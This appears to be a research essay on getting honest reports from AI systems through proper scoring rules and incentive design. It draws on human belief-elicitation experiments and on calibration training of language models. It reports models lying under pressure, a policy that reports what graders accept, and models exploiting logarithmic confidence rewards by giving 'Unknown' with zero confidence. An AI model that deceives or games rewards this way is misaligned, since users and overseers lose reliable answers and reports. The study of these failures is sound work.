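# Getting honest reports from AI systems with limited reasoning and short lookahead

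## Honest reports, rewards and limited agents

Much of what people want from an AI system is a report, such as an answer to a question, a probability, or an account of what the system has just done. The person who receives the report often cannot check it, or would need to do so much work to check it that the report would be pointless. Statisticians and economists have studied this problem for human forecasters and bidders since the mid-twentieth century, and they have found rules under which people who want the highest payment do best by saying what they believe. It is less clear whether such rules also work on AI systems, because developers train these systems with rewards instead of paying them, and the systems reason imperfectly and may look only a little way ahead.

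Suppose a programmer asks a language model (a system trained to produce text) whether a few hundred lines of code are correct. The programmer can run some tests, but they may miss a subtle fault. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case of this kind, where the code contains failures that a human engineer would miss. If the model answers "yes", the programmer can't tell from the answer alone whether it is the model's own assessment, what users tend to like hearing, or what a grader would have marked as right during training.

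Asking a model more plainly does not ensure an honest answer, because models under pressure sometimes contradict what they say when asked neutrally. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 30 models, using about 1,500 examples that each concern a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers gave each model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose. They also asked about the same fact neutrally three times, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They counted a lie when the statement under pressure contradicted a belief on which the neutral answers agreed. Among the ten models whose rates they list, the share of examples with lies ranged from 26.6 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 percent (Grok 2).

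Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not describe current systems. The method also requires a neutral question to compare against. Ren and colleagues treat a model's consistent answers without pressure as its belief, which seems reasonable for the poverty rate. The programmer has no such baseline, because nobody knows whether "is this code correct?" is a neutral question for a model trained with rewards for pleasing programmers.

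### Honest reports and truthful answers

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes honesty, which means reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which means saying what is true. It also defines an "undeluded" system as one that believes only true things. A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, but a system can honestly report false beliefs or misreport true ones.

Friedl and colleagues, who define honesty formally with causal diagrams, use a football referee to illustrate honesty without truth. The referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When they wrongly report a player offside, he believes them and calls it, so his call is honest but false. The programmer example can show the reverse. The model judges the code to be broken but says it is fine because the programmer plainly hopes so. The model had misread a loop and the code is in fact fine,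 so its answer is truthful but dishonest. *Representation Engineering* (2023) notes that what a truthful model asserts is correct whether or not the model believes it.

A model that knows more will score better on a test of factual questions, even if it is no more inclined to say what it believes. Ren and colleagues complain that developers have often presented such scores as evidence of honesty.

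An honest system can still be wrong or uninformative. *Truthful AI* points out that a system can satisfy a strict rule against contradicting its own beliefs by coming to believe the false things it says, and that training that rewarded both honesty and some false statements could push it to do so. A system that says nothing also satisfies the rule. What counts as an honest report also depends on the question. When a model is 60 percent sure that the code is correct, the honest report is "correct" if the programmer asked for its best guess, and 0.6 if the programmer asked for a probability.

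### Rules under which honesty pays

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports into outcomes and rewards. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. A mechanism is incentive compatible if an agent that maximises its reward does best by reporting honestly. In the strongest version, honest reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other agents do.

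The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, considers a bidder who values the object at $40. If the highest other bid is $30, bids of $40 and $50 both win at $30. If the highest other bid is $45, a bid of $40 loses, while a bid of $50 wins at $45, which is $5 more than the object is worth to the bidder. Bidding above one's value only adds unprofitable wins, and bidding below it only gives up profitable ones. Truthful bidding, meaning bidding one's real value, is therefore a dominant strategy.

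A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by stating the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The oldest familiar example comes from weather forecasting, in Brier's (1950) *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is a penalty, so lower is better.

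Let the agent believe that the event has probability b, and let it report r. With probability b the event happens and the penalty is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − b it does not, and the penalty is r². The expected penalty is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = r² − 2br + b = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term, b(1 − b), depends only on the belief, so the report does not affect it. The term (r − b)² is zero when r = b and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one.

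Squaring the distance between report and outcome makes the honest report the best one. If the penalty were the plain distance, the expected penalty would be b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r, which is a straight line in r. An agent with b = 0.7 would then do best to report 1, and an agent with b below one half would do best to report 0.

Brier's score is useful because it compares the report with the outcome, so nobody has to observe the agent's belief. Plain assertions can be scored the same way. Friedl and colleagues imagine that an infallible video check scores every call the referee makes. His best policy is then to call whatever he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong. Rewarding truth can therefore make honesty optimal, provided that someone eventually learns the outcome, the agent cares about its average score, and the report doesn't change the outcome. The first condition is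 already hard to meet for the programmer's question.

The agent also has to act as the theory says, and people often do not. The clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs tells applicants that ranking jobs in their real order of preference is the best strategy, and under its algorithm this is true for practical purposes. Yet in evidence that Li collects, 17 percent of surveyed applicants said they had submitted some other ranking, and 23 percent of recent participants did so in a paid experiment with the same algorithm. Some students applying to degree programmes in Israel and Hungary ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one. Distrust may explain part of this, and it is sometimes reasonable, since applicants in an earlier version of the medical match were told that honest ranking was optimal when it was not.

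### What a reward does to a trained system

In the auction and the job match, the designer deals with people who already want something. In training, the developer instead has the model produce many outputs, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which the score is a proxy for what the developer really wants, often the output of a second model trained to predict human preferences, and algorithms called policy gradient methods raise the average score.

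This procedure doesn't require the model to understand the scoring rule or to want a high score. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner gives the example of a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. Those computations may concern only trash and bins, and then the robot becomes disposed to tidy without any particular interest in the reward button. Turner limits the argument to policy gradient methods without a learned model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, cites Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models are a further complication because they have read a good deal about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen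 thoughts about reward that they already have. The question of honesty doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because training selected behaviour that scored well, whatever the trained system wants.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a small mathematical model of that selection in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a language model as a mixture of fixed ways of behaving, or policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ and earns average reward rᵢ on the training tasks, and the weights sum to one. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number, and training moves these numbers in the direction that raises the mixture's average reward R fastest. The number behind wᵢ then changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R), so it rises for policies that earn more than R. In the long run, every policy that earns less than the maximum disappears.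 If two policies tie for the maximum, the gap between their numbers changes in proportion to (wᵢ − wⱼ), so the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead.

The result about ties applies to honest reporting. Suppose one policy reports what the model believes, another reports what the grader will accept, and the two reports coincide on every training question. Both policies then earn the same reward. In this model of training, the policy that was more common beforehand becomes even more common relative to the other, and the reward does not determine which policy that is.

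Barzdukas and colleagues also built such a mixture in a small language model. They taught it to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent under label A and fell from 40 percent to zero under label B, although the questions were identical. The researchers put the two policies in by hand and do not expect natural failures to look like this, but the experiment shows that success on the rewarded questions can leave behaviour on other questions undetermined. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. *Mitigating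 Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that this can happen when training approximately maximises average reward.

"Honesty is optimal" can therefore mean that an agent which reasoned correctly about the rule would choose to be honest, which is what the Brier derivation establishes. It can also mean that training under the rule would settle on honest behaviour. Friedl and colleagues draw a related distinction between mechanism design, which takes an agent's aims as fixed and arranges the situation around them, and training, which shapes the aims. An auctioneer has to hand over the object every time, whereas a developer hopes that the model will stay honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

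The two meanings differ even in the simplest case. An agent that believes an event has a probability of 0.7 but reports 0.8 raises its expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.22, so honesty is optimal by only 0.01. But if the belief is well founded, the event happens seven times in ten, and in those cases the exaggerated report has the lower penalty (0.04 against 0.09). The honest report more than makes up the difference in the other three cases. Training on many forecasts will average this out, and may produce honest reports even from a system that could not explain the rule. With few forecasts, training may well reinforce exaggeration.

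### Three kinds of limit

People say loosely that an agent is "short-sighted" or "boundedly rational", and this covers at least three different conditions.

One difficulty is reasoning about hypothetical cases. To see that $40 is the right bid, the bidder has to compare bids separately for each thing the others might do. Someone who skips this comparison notices only that bidding $50 wins more often. Li has proposed a criterion, obvious strategy-proofness, for rules under which agents don't need to make the comparison.

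Another limitation is an inability to plan. This is the first meaning of short lookahead, where lookahead is how many of its own future moves an agent takes into account. Li's example is chess. When White can force a win, the winning strategy has no bad outcomes and no departure from it can do better. Real players still often miss it, because recognising it means working out their own moves far in advance.

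Short lookahead can also describe an agent's objective. Such an agent may predict distant consequences well but give them no weight, because its objective counts only near rewards. Suppose a false answer gains a model one point now, but an audit three steps later would deduct five. A model that cannot plan answers falsely because it does not predict the audit, while a model with a near-reward objective predicts the audit and answers falsely anyway. Explaining the audit might help with the first model but not the second, whereas applying the penalty at the moment of the answer should work on both. Better reasoning removes the inability to plan, but a near-reward objective can in principle persist however well the model reasons. A developer cannot be sure of producing such an objective just by not counting rewards after the first step. That limits what training selects on, but it does not guarantee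 that the trained system ignores everything later.

Limited reasoning and short lookahead can make an agent more or less honest. An agent may lie because it doesn't see that honesty would serve it better, as may have happened with the medical graduates who rearranged their rankings. But the same limits can make lying harder. An honest agent can answer every follow-up question from the same belief, while a liar has to work out what the questioner already knows, invent something that fits, and keep to it. An agent that reasons poorly or looks only one step ahead may not manage this. If a lie would bring a benefit only many steps later, an agent that can't plan that far can't use it, and an agent that counts only near rewards has no reason to try.

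How much protection this gives depends on the lie. Telling every programmer that the code is fine takes no planning, and Ren and colleagues found models lying in short, straightforward scenarios. They also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models came from several developers with different training methods, and Ren and colleagues credit the better honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning, so we can't conclude from these correlations that stronger reasoning causes lying. But the correlations are a reason to doubt that models will become honest simply because their reasoning and lookahead improve.

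## People paid for their probabilities: the binarized scoring rule

Experimental economists often need to know what participants believe, for instance how likely they think it is that an opponent will cooperate. For a long time they paid for these reports with a quadratic scoring rule, which bases the payment on the Brier score. Suppose an experimenter pays $100 × (1 − squared error). Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.2 and reports 0.2 gets $96 if it doesn't happen and $36 if it does, an average of $84. Reporting 0.5 pays $75 either way. The honest report pays more on average, but a risk-averse person will give up some of that average for more certainty, and so may prefer to report a probability closer to 0.5.

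Participants' reports did lean towards the middle. Economists came to blame risk aversion and looked for rules that would make honesty optimal whatever a person's attitude to risk, as *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) describes.

### Paying with chances of a prize

*ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides by Healy, traces the solution to Leonard Savage, who suggested in 1971 that experimenters could pay in probabilities instead of dollars. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published a version called the binarized scoring rule in 2013. The participant reports a probability r for an event, then enters a lottery for a fixed prize, say $8. The chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happened and 1 − r² if it did not. To run the lottery without showing anyone a formula, the experimenter can draw two random numbers between 0 and 1.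 If the event happened, the participant wins when r is above the smaller number. If it didn't, the participant wins when r is below the larger one.

The participant ends up with either $8 or nothing, so anyone who prefers $8 should want the highest overall chance of winning it, however risk-averse they are. That chance is one minus the expected Brier penalty, so the honest report is again the only one that maximizes it. This works out as follows for a participant with a belief of 0.2.

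| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

For a participant who believes the probability is 0.2, reporting 0.3 lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, costing eight cents on average. It still looks like a good trade, since it adds 15 points if the event happens and takes away only 5 if it doesn't. To see that it is a bad trade, the participant has to weight the two cases by their probabilities. Healy and Kagel call this step subjective-objective reduction, because it combines the participant's own belief about the event with the stated chances in the lottery. The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that people do this step correctly.

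Changing the formula wouldn't remove the weak penalty for small misreports. Each possible report gives one chance of winning if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If we plot the overall chance of winning against the belief b, each report is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, because chances lie between 0 and 1. Let G(b) be the upper edge of these lines, which is the best chance available to someone with belief b. The slope of G can rise by at most 2 as b goes from 0 to 1. A small misreport of size d lowers the chance of winning by about d² times half the rate at which the slope is rising at b. Under the binarized quadratic rule, the slope rises at a constant rate of 2, so the loss is d² at every belief. Healy shows that under any other proper rule that rewards reports with a chance of winning a prize, the slope rises more slowly at some beliefs. A bigger prize would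 increase the expected loss in dollars, but not the loss in the chance of winning.

In early tests, the new rule outperformed the quadratic rule. Hossain and Okui found this when each participant used both rules, and *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) found it when different participants used each rule. But the new rule could still produce many dishonest reports, even if it did better than the quadratic rule.

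### The Pittsburgh experiments

To detect dishonest reports, a researcher has to know what the participant believes, so Danz and colleagues told participants the correct probability. A computer selected a red or a blue urn at random, and the screen stated the chance of red, for example eight in ten. The participant then reported the probability that the selected urn was red. Someone who understood the task and wanted the prize should have repeated the stated chance, so the researchers counted any other number as a false report.

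Each treatment had about 60 participants, who did this for ten rounds. The researchers told all of them, truthfully, that they would have the largest chance of winning $8 by reporting their most accurate guess. The treatments differed in what else participants learned about the payments:

- In the Information treatment, they read how the lottery worked, saw the two chances of winning for any report they considered, and saw the chance they had earned after each round.
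- The Calculator treatment added a tool that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report.
- In the No Information treatment, they learned nothing more about the payments.
- In the Description treatment, they read a short account of the draw with two random numbers, without figures.
- In the Feedback treatment, they started like the No Information group but saw the chance they had earned after each round.

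The next table shows the percentage of reports that were false. Its last two columns cover only stated chances other than 50 percent, and leave out the few reports that fell on the opposite side of 50 percent from the stated chance.

| Treatment | All | Stated chance 50% | Other stated chances | Towards the middle | Towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
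| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| No Information | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |

Participants with full information misreported more than half of the stated chances that were not 50 percent. Those without it misreported about a fifth, and most of the difference came from reports that moved towards 50 percent. Confusion about the question can't explain the difference, because both groups answered the same question under the same payment rule. Risk aversion didn't seem to be responsible either, since participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports.

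The calculator helped only partly. Danz and colleagues used the differences between treatments to attribute roughly 38 percent of the false reports in the Information treatment (excluding stated chances of 50 percent) to the task itself, 25 percent to failure to combine the chances, and 37 percent to some other feature of the incentives. That feature could plausibly be hedging. One participant explained that a report of 50 gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected, and mostly reported 50. The average false report in the Information treatment was off by 0.167, which lowers the chance of winning by less than three percentage points.

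The Feedback treatment is further evidence that the information caused the misreporting, because the same people misreported more as they learned what their reports had earned. It is weaker evidence that people shifted their reports towards the middle. Danz and colleagues describe the change as a growing centre bias, but in their figures the larger increase is in reports that moved towards the nearer extreme. Perhaps some participants were reacting to the last result, as the previous section suggested training might do when there are few forecasts.

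The distortion can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues reran a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimate their chance of winning an addition tournament. When participants weren't told the details of the payments, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men who performed equally well. When they were told, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher who ran only the second version would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

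### Behavioural incentive compatibility

Danz and colleagues conclude that a mechanism should be incentive compatible in behaviour as well as in theory, and they propose two minimal conditions. Telling people about the incentives should make their reports more honest, and most people who choose directly among the payments should pick the one that is best according to the theory. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) divides the available tests along the same lines. Indirect tests examine behaviour within the mechanism, as in the comparison of Information with No Information, while direct tests examine how people respond to the incentives alone.

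To test the binarized rule directly, the researchers offered 162 participants a menu of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue. In one pair, the red ticket had a 96 percent chance of winning and the blue ticket had a 36 percent chance. Participants knew how likely each colour was to count and did not have to report a belief. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When red had a 20 percent chance of counting, about half chose a pair whose two chances of winning were closer together than in the best pair, and about a fifth chose one whose chances were further apart.

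The older quadratic rule also failed the indirect test. False reports rose from 25.6 to 39.2 percent (again leaving out stated chances of 50 percent) when participants knew the incentives. The 2024 paper concludes that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs are not behaviourally incentive compatible. According to the accompanying *Data and Code* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), the paper's figures reuse data from four experiments, including the Pittsburgh one, so the paper is not fully independent confirmation.

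An experimenter could hide the figures, and in the Pittsburgh data this gave the most accurate reports. But the participants then had little except the researchers' word to tell them that honesty paid, and only one of the 60 asked to see the payment rule afterwards. It is hard to credit the incentives for the participants' honesty when the participants didn't know what the incentives were. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the figures too, since incentives are supposed to drive people towards the truth.

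### Disputes and simpler questions

Healy and Kagel did not find the same problem. They put participants in teams of two who had to agree on a report, and read the teams' chats for signs of deliberate manipulation. When participants worked alone on an easy question (12 red marbles out of 20), 96.6 percent answered correctly under the binarized rule with its details displayed, and 92.1 percent without the details. On a question about a fair coin, 84.8 percent answered correctly with the details and 93.7 percent without. Only two teams under the binarized rule openly reported a probability different from the belief they had stated. More teams experimented with the payment calculator, mainly when they did not know the answer. One team, asked about the capital of Australia, raised its report from 90 to 100 because the calculator showed a higher chance of winning at 100.

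Healy also tried a linear rule, under which anyone with a belief above one half does best by reporting 100 percent. Among the first thirty or so participants, only one mentioned this in the chat, and that person's partner dismissed the idea. So people may report honestly under a rule that rewards exaggeration because their limited reasoning keeps them from working out how to exploit it. A high rate of honest reports is therefore poor evidence that the incentives are working.

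Differences between the screens may explain the disagreement with the Pittsburgh results. Healy suggests that a slider invites imprecise answers and that the Pittsburgh participants may have overlooked the stated chance, which changed from screen to screen. But the No Information group also used a slider and did much better, so Healy's explanation works only if the payment figures distracted people. He suggests this himself, saying that details get in the way on easy problems but may help people focus on harder ones.

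Other replications have not resolved this. A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the centre bias, but it reanalyses the original data, so it doesn't test whether other people would behave the same way. In *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) planned a test with 140 new participants but recorded only eight. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another incentive-compatible method with simply asking people for their beliefs. The summary *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that the two methods' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

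Healy's preferred alternative is a price list. Each of its 100 rows offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the last. The participant's report is the row at which they switch from the event to the stated chance, and the experimenter pays out one row at random. A participant who misreports gets the option they like less in some rows, so nobody has to combine probabilities across cases. But the penalty for a small misreport is even weaker. Reporting 0.3 with a belief of 0.2 lowers the chance of winning the $8 by about half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule.

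Danz and colleagues prefer to ask for less precision. An experimenter can ask which of two outcomes is more likely and pay only if the answer is right. A participant who gives one outcome a probability of 0.7 expects to win 70 percent of the time by answering honestly and 30 percent by answering dishonestly, a difference that is easy to notice. The experimenter no longer learns whether the belief was 0.7 or 0.9, and the incentive to answer honestly still weakens as the belief approaches one half. Danz and colleagues also doubt that participants hold exact probabilities. *Eliciting beliefs is a difficult task* (2022), a post on the blog Market Designer, makes the same point. If participants have no exact belief to report, a finer scale only adds noise.

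### From participants to trained models

The Pittsburgh participants show that people can fail to report honestly even when honesty is optimal and they have been told so. Training may avoid this failure, since it can work on a model that doesn't understand the rule. It also doesn't favor cautious reports for being safe, because only the average reward matters. It therefore doesn't need the binarized lottery, which would give the same average reward as the plain score but with more noise.

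The weak penalty is also less of a problem for a model trained on many examples than for a person who plays ten rounds and could hardly notice it. It becomes a problem again if anything else in the reward favours a different report. Suppose graders also like confident answers and add a bonus of c times the report r to the score. The expected reward is then highest at r = b + c/2, where b is the model's belief, so a bonus of at most 0.2 would raise reports by 0.1.

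The human experiments are a closer analogy for a model that reads about a scoring rule in its instructions and then decides what to say. Such a model might hedge as the students did, because it learned from text that people wrote, or it might do the arithmetic correctly, and we can't determine which from experiments on students.

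## Language models rewarded for stating their confidence

Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is why hallucinations (plausible but false statements) survive the later stages of training. They trace the first hallucinations to the earliest stage, when a model learns to imitate text, because no pattern in the text lets it predict a one-off fact such as a stranger's birthday. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

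Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Such scores influence which data, algorithms and models developers choose. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

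### When an answer beats "I don't know"

One remedy, long used in school exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L on average. If L = t/(1 − t), this average is positive exactly when p > t. With a deduction of 1, answering therefore scores better on average than "I don't know" only above 50 percent confidence. A deduction of 3 raises the threshold to 75 percent, and 9 raises it to 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when that is acceptable and otherwise abstain.

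They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Stating the stakes helped all four. With a one-point deduction for each error, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models responded better than the Pittsburgh participants, who reported less honestly once they knew the incentives, but deciding whether to answer is easier than stating a probability. The models still guessed far too often. With deductions of 3 and 9, all four had negative averages, and each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

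Grading also affects which methods developers use. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent under ordinary grading, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the method. With a stated deduction of one point, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

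### Adding a score for confidence

A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Training on many thresholds is possible in principle, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt, which put the threshold in the prompt, failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds. Alternatively, the model can state its confidence q first, and the threshold t can come afterwards. The model then counts as having answered if q is at least t. Healy's price list works the same way, with each row as a threshold.

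*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging the score over all thresholds gives a strictly proper scoring rule. At a threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering is again worthwhile only when the probability p of being right is greater than t. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, thresholds up to the stated confidence q contribute q to the average for a right answer and −q for a wrong one. Thresholds above q count as abstentions and contribute q − q² either way. On average, a right answer therefore earns 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earns −q².

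Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already arrived at the same reward more directly. They give the model a point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), just as it was for the forecaster. The expected reward is then

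p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

When the model states its confidence honestly, the last term is zero and the average reward is p². Suppose the model is choosing between an answer that is right with probability 0.6 and another that is right with probability 0.3. With honest confidence, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second earns 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly.

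### How a proper rule can spoil the answer

A language model chooses the answer whose success it has to predict, unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose whether it rains. The easiest prediction is that an absurd answer will be wrong, so if the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy, and its accuracy fell to zero.

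Adding a point for correctness solves the problem for the Brier score but not for every proper rule. The logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and it is strictly proper. With the extra point, an honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is p minus the entropy of p, a measure of uncertainty (here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). This is negative when p is below about 0.65, whereas a surely wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0. The reward can even favour the worse of two genuine attempts, since an answer with a 30 percent chance earns −0.31 on average and one with a 10 percent chance earns −0.23.

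The logarithmic reward penalizes unexpected successes. At a stated confidence of 1 percent, it is about −3.6 if the answer is right and −0.01 if it is wrong, so the model scores higher with a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule preserves the incentive to give the answer most likely to be right only if, at every stated confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Their own reward just meets this condition, because at zero confidence both earn nothing. Doubling the weight of its Brier penalty would violate the condition. An honest answer with probability p of being right would then earn p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half.

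### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the information it needed. They also ran the training on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. For comparison, they trained models with a reward for correctness alone and asked for their confidence afterwards.

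Answers were sorted into ten bands by stated confidence, and calibration error is the average gap between the confidence in each band and the share of its answers that were right. The table also gives results on other question sets, which the models were not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
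|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy on the trained tasks and greatly reduced calibration error. On unfamiliar tasks, the reward for correctness alone left the models worse calibrated than before training. The confidence reward roughly halved the calibration error on these tasks, but the error still averaged more than 20 percentage points, which is large.

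A low calibration error can also mislead, because a model that always stated its average accuracy would have almost no calibration error. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the model trained for correctness alone looked well calibrated because it always stated 85 to 100 percent confidence and happened to be right about 90 percent of the time. A more informative measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On HotpotQA, this was 69 percent with the confidence reward and 50 percent, no better than chance, without it. In mathematics, it was 67 percent with the confidence reward and 78 percent for a separate model trained to judge the answers.

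The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than from reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. So a model can learn to state better probabilities without working out why they are rewarded. The gain varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

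### When models exploit the reward

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic reward on a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The model soon began giving invalid answers with zero confidence almost every time, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. On HotpotQA, the same reward lowered accuracy only slightly, to 59.5 percent.

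Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, then found the exploit on ordinary datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards, each of which includes a point for a correct answer. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of math problems, and the HotpotQA questions again have paragraphs missing.

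| Score added for confidence | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| Brier, double weight | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Logarithmic | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Logarithmic, about one fifth weight | 31% | 43% | 63% | 21% |

The unsafe rewards did proportionally more damage on the hard HotpotQA questions than on the easy ones. The theory predicts this because a model has more to gain from giving up on questions it is likely to get wrong. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The weakened logarithmic score, which is safe for any stated confidence above 1/203, did no visible harm.

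The theory doesn't predict when a model will find the exploit. On the hard BigMath questions, the model was right only about a third of the time, far below the 0.65 threshold, yet it mostly kept trying. Tan and colleagues leave the reason open. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and perhaps the model rarely gave a hopeless answer with very low confidence on these problems. If so, it stayed honest because it had not found the exploit, much as Healy's participants overlooked the profitable exaggeration under the linear rule. With more training or more exploration, the model might find it.

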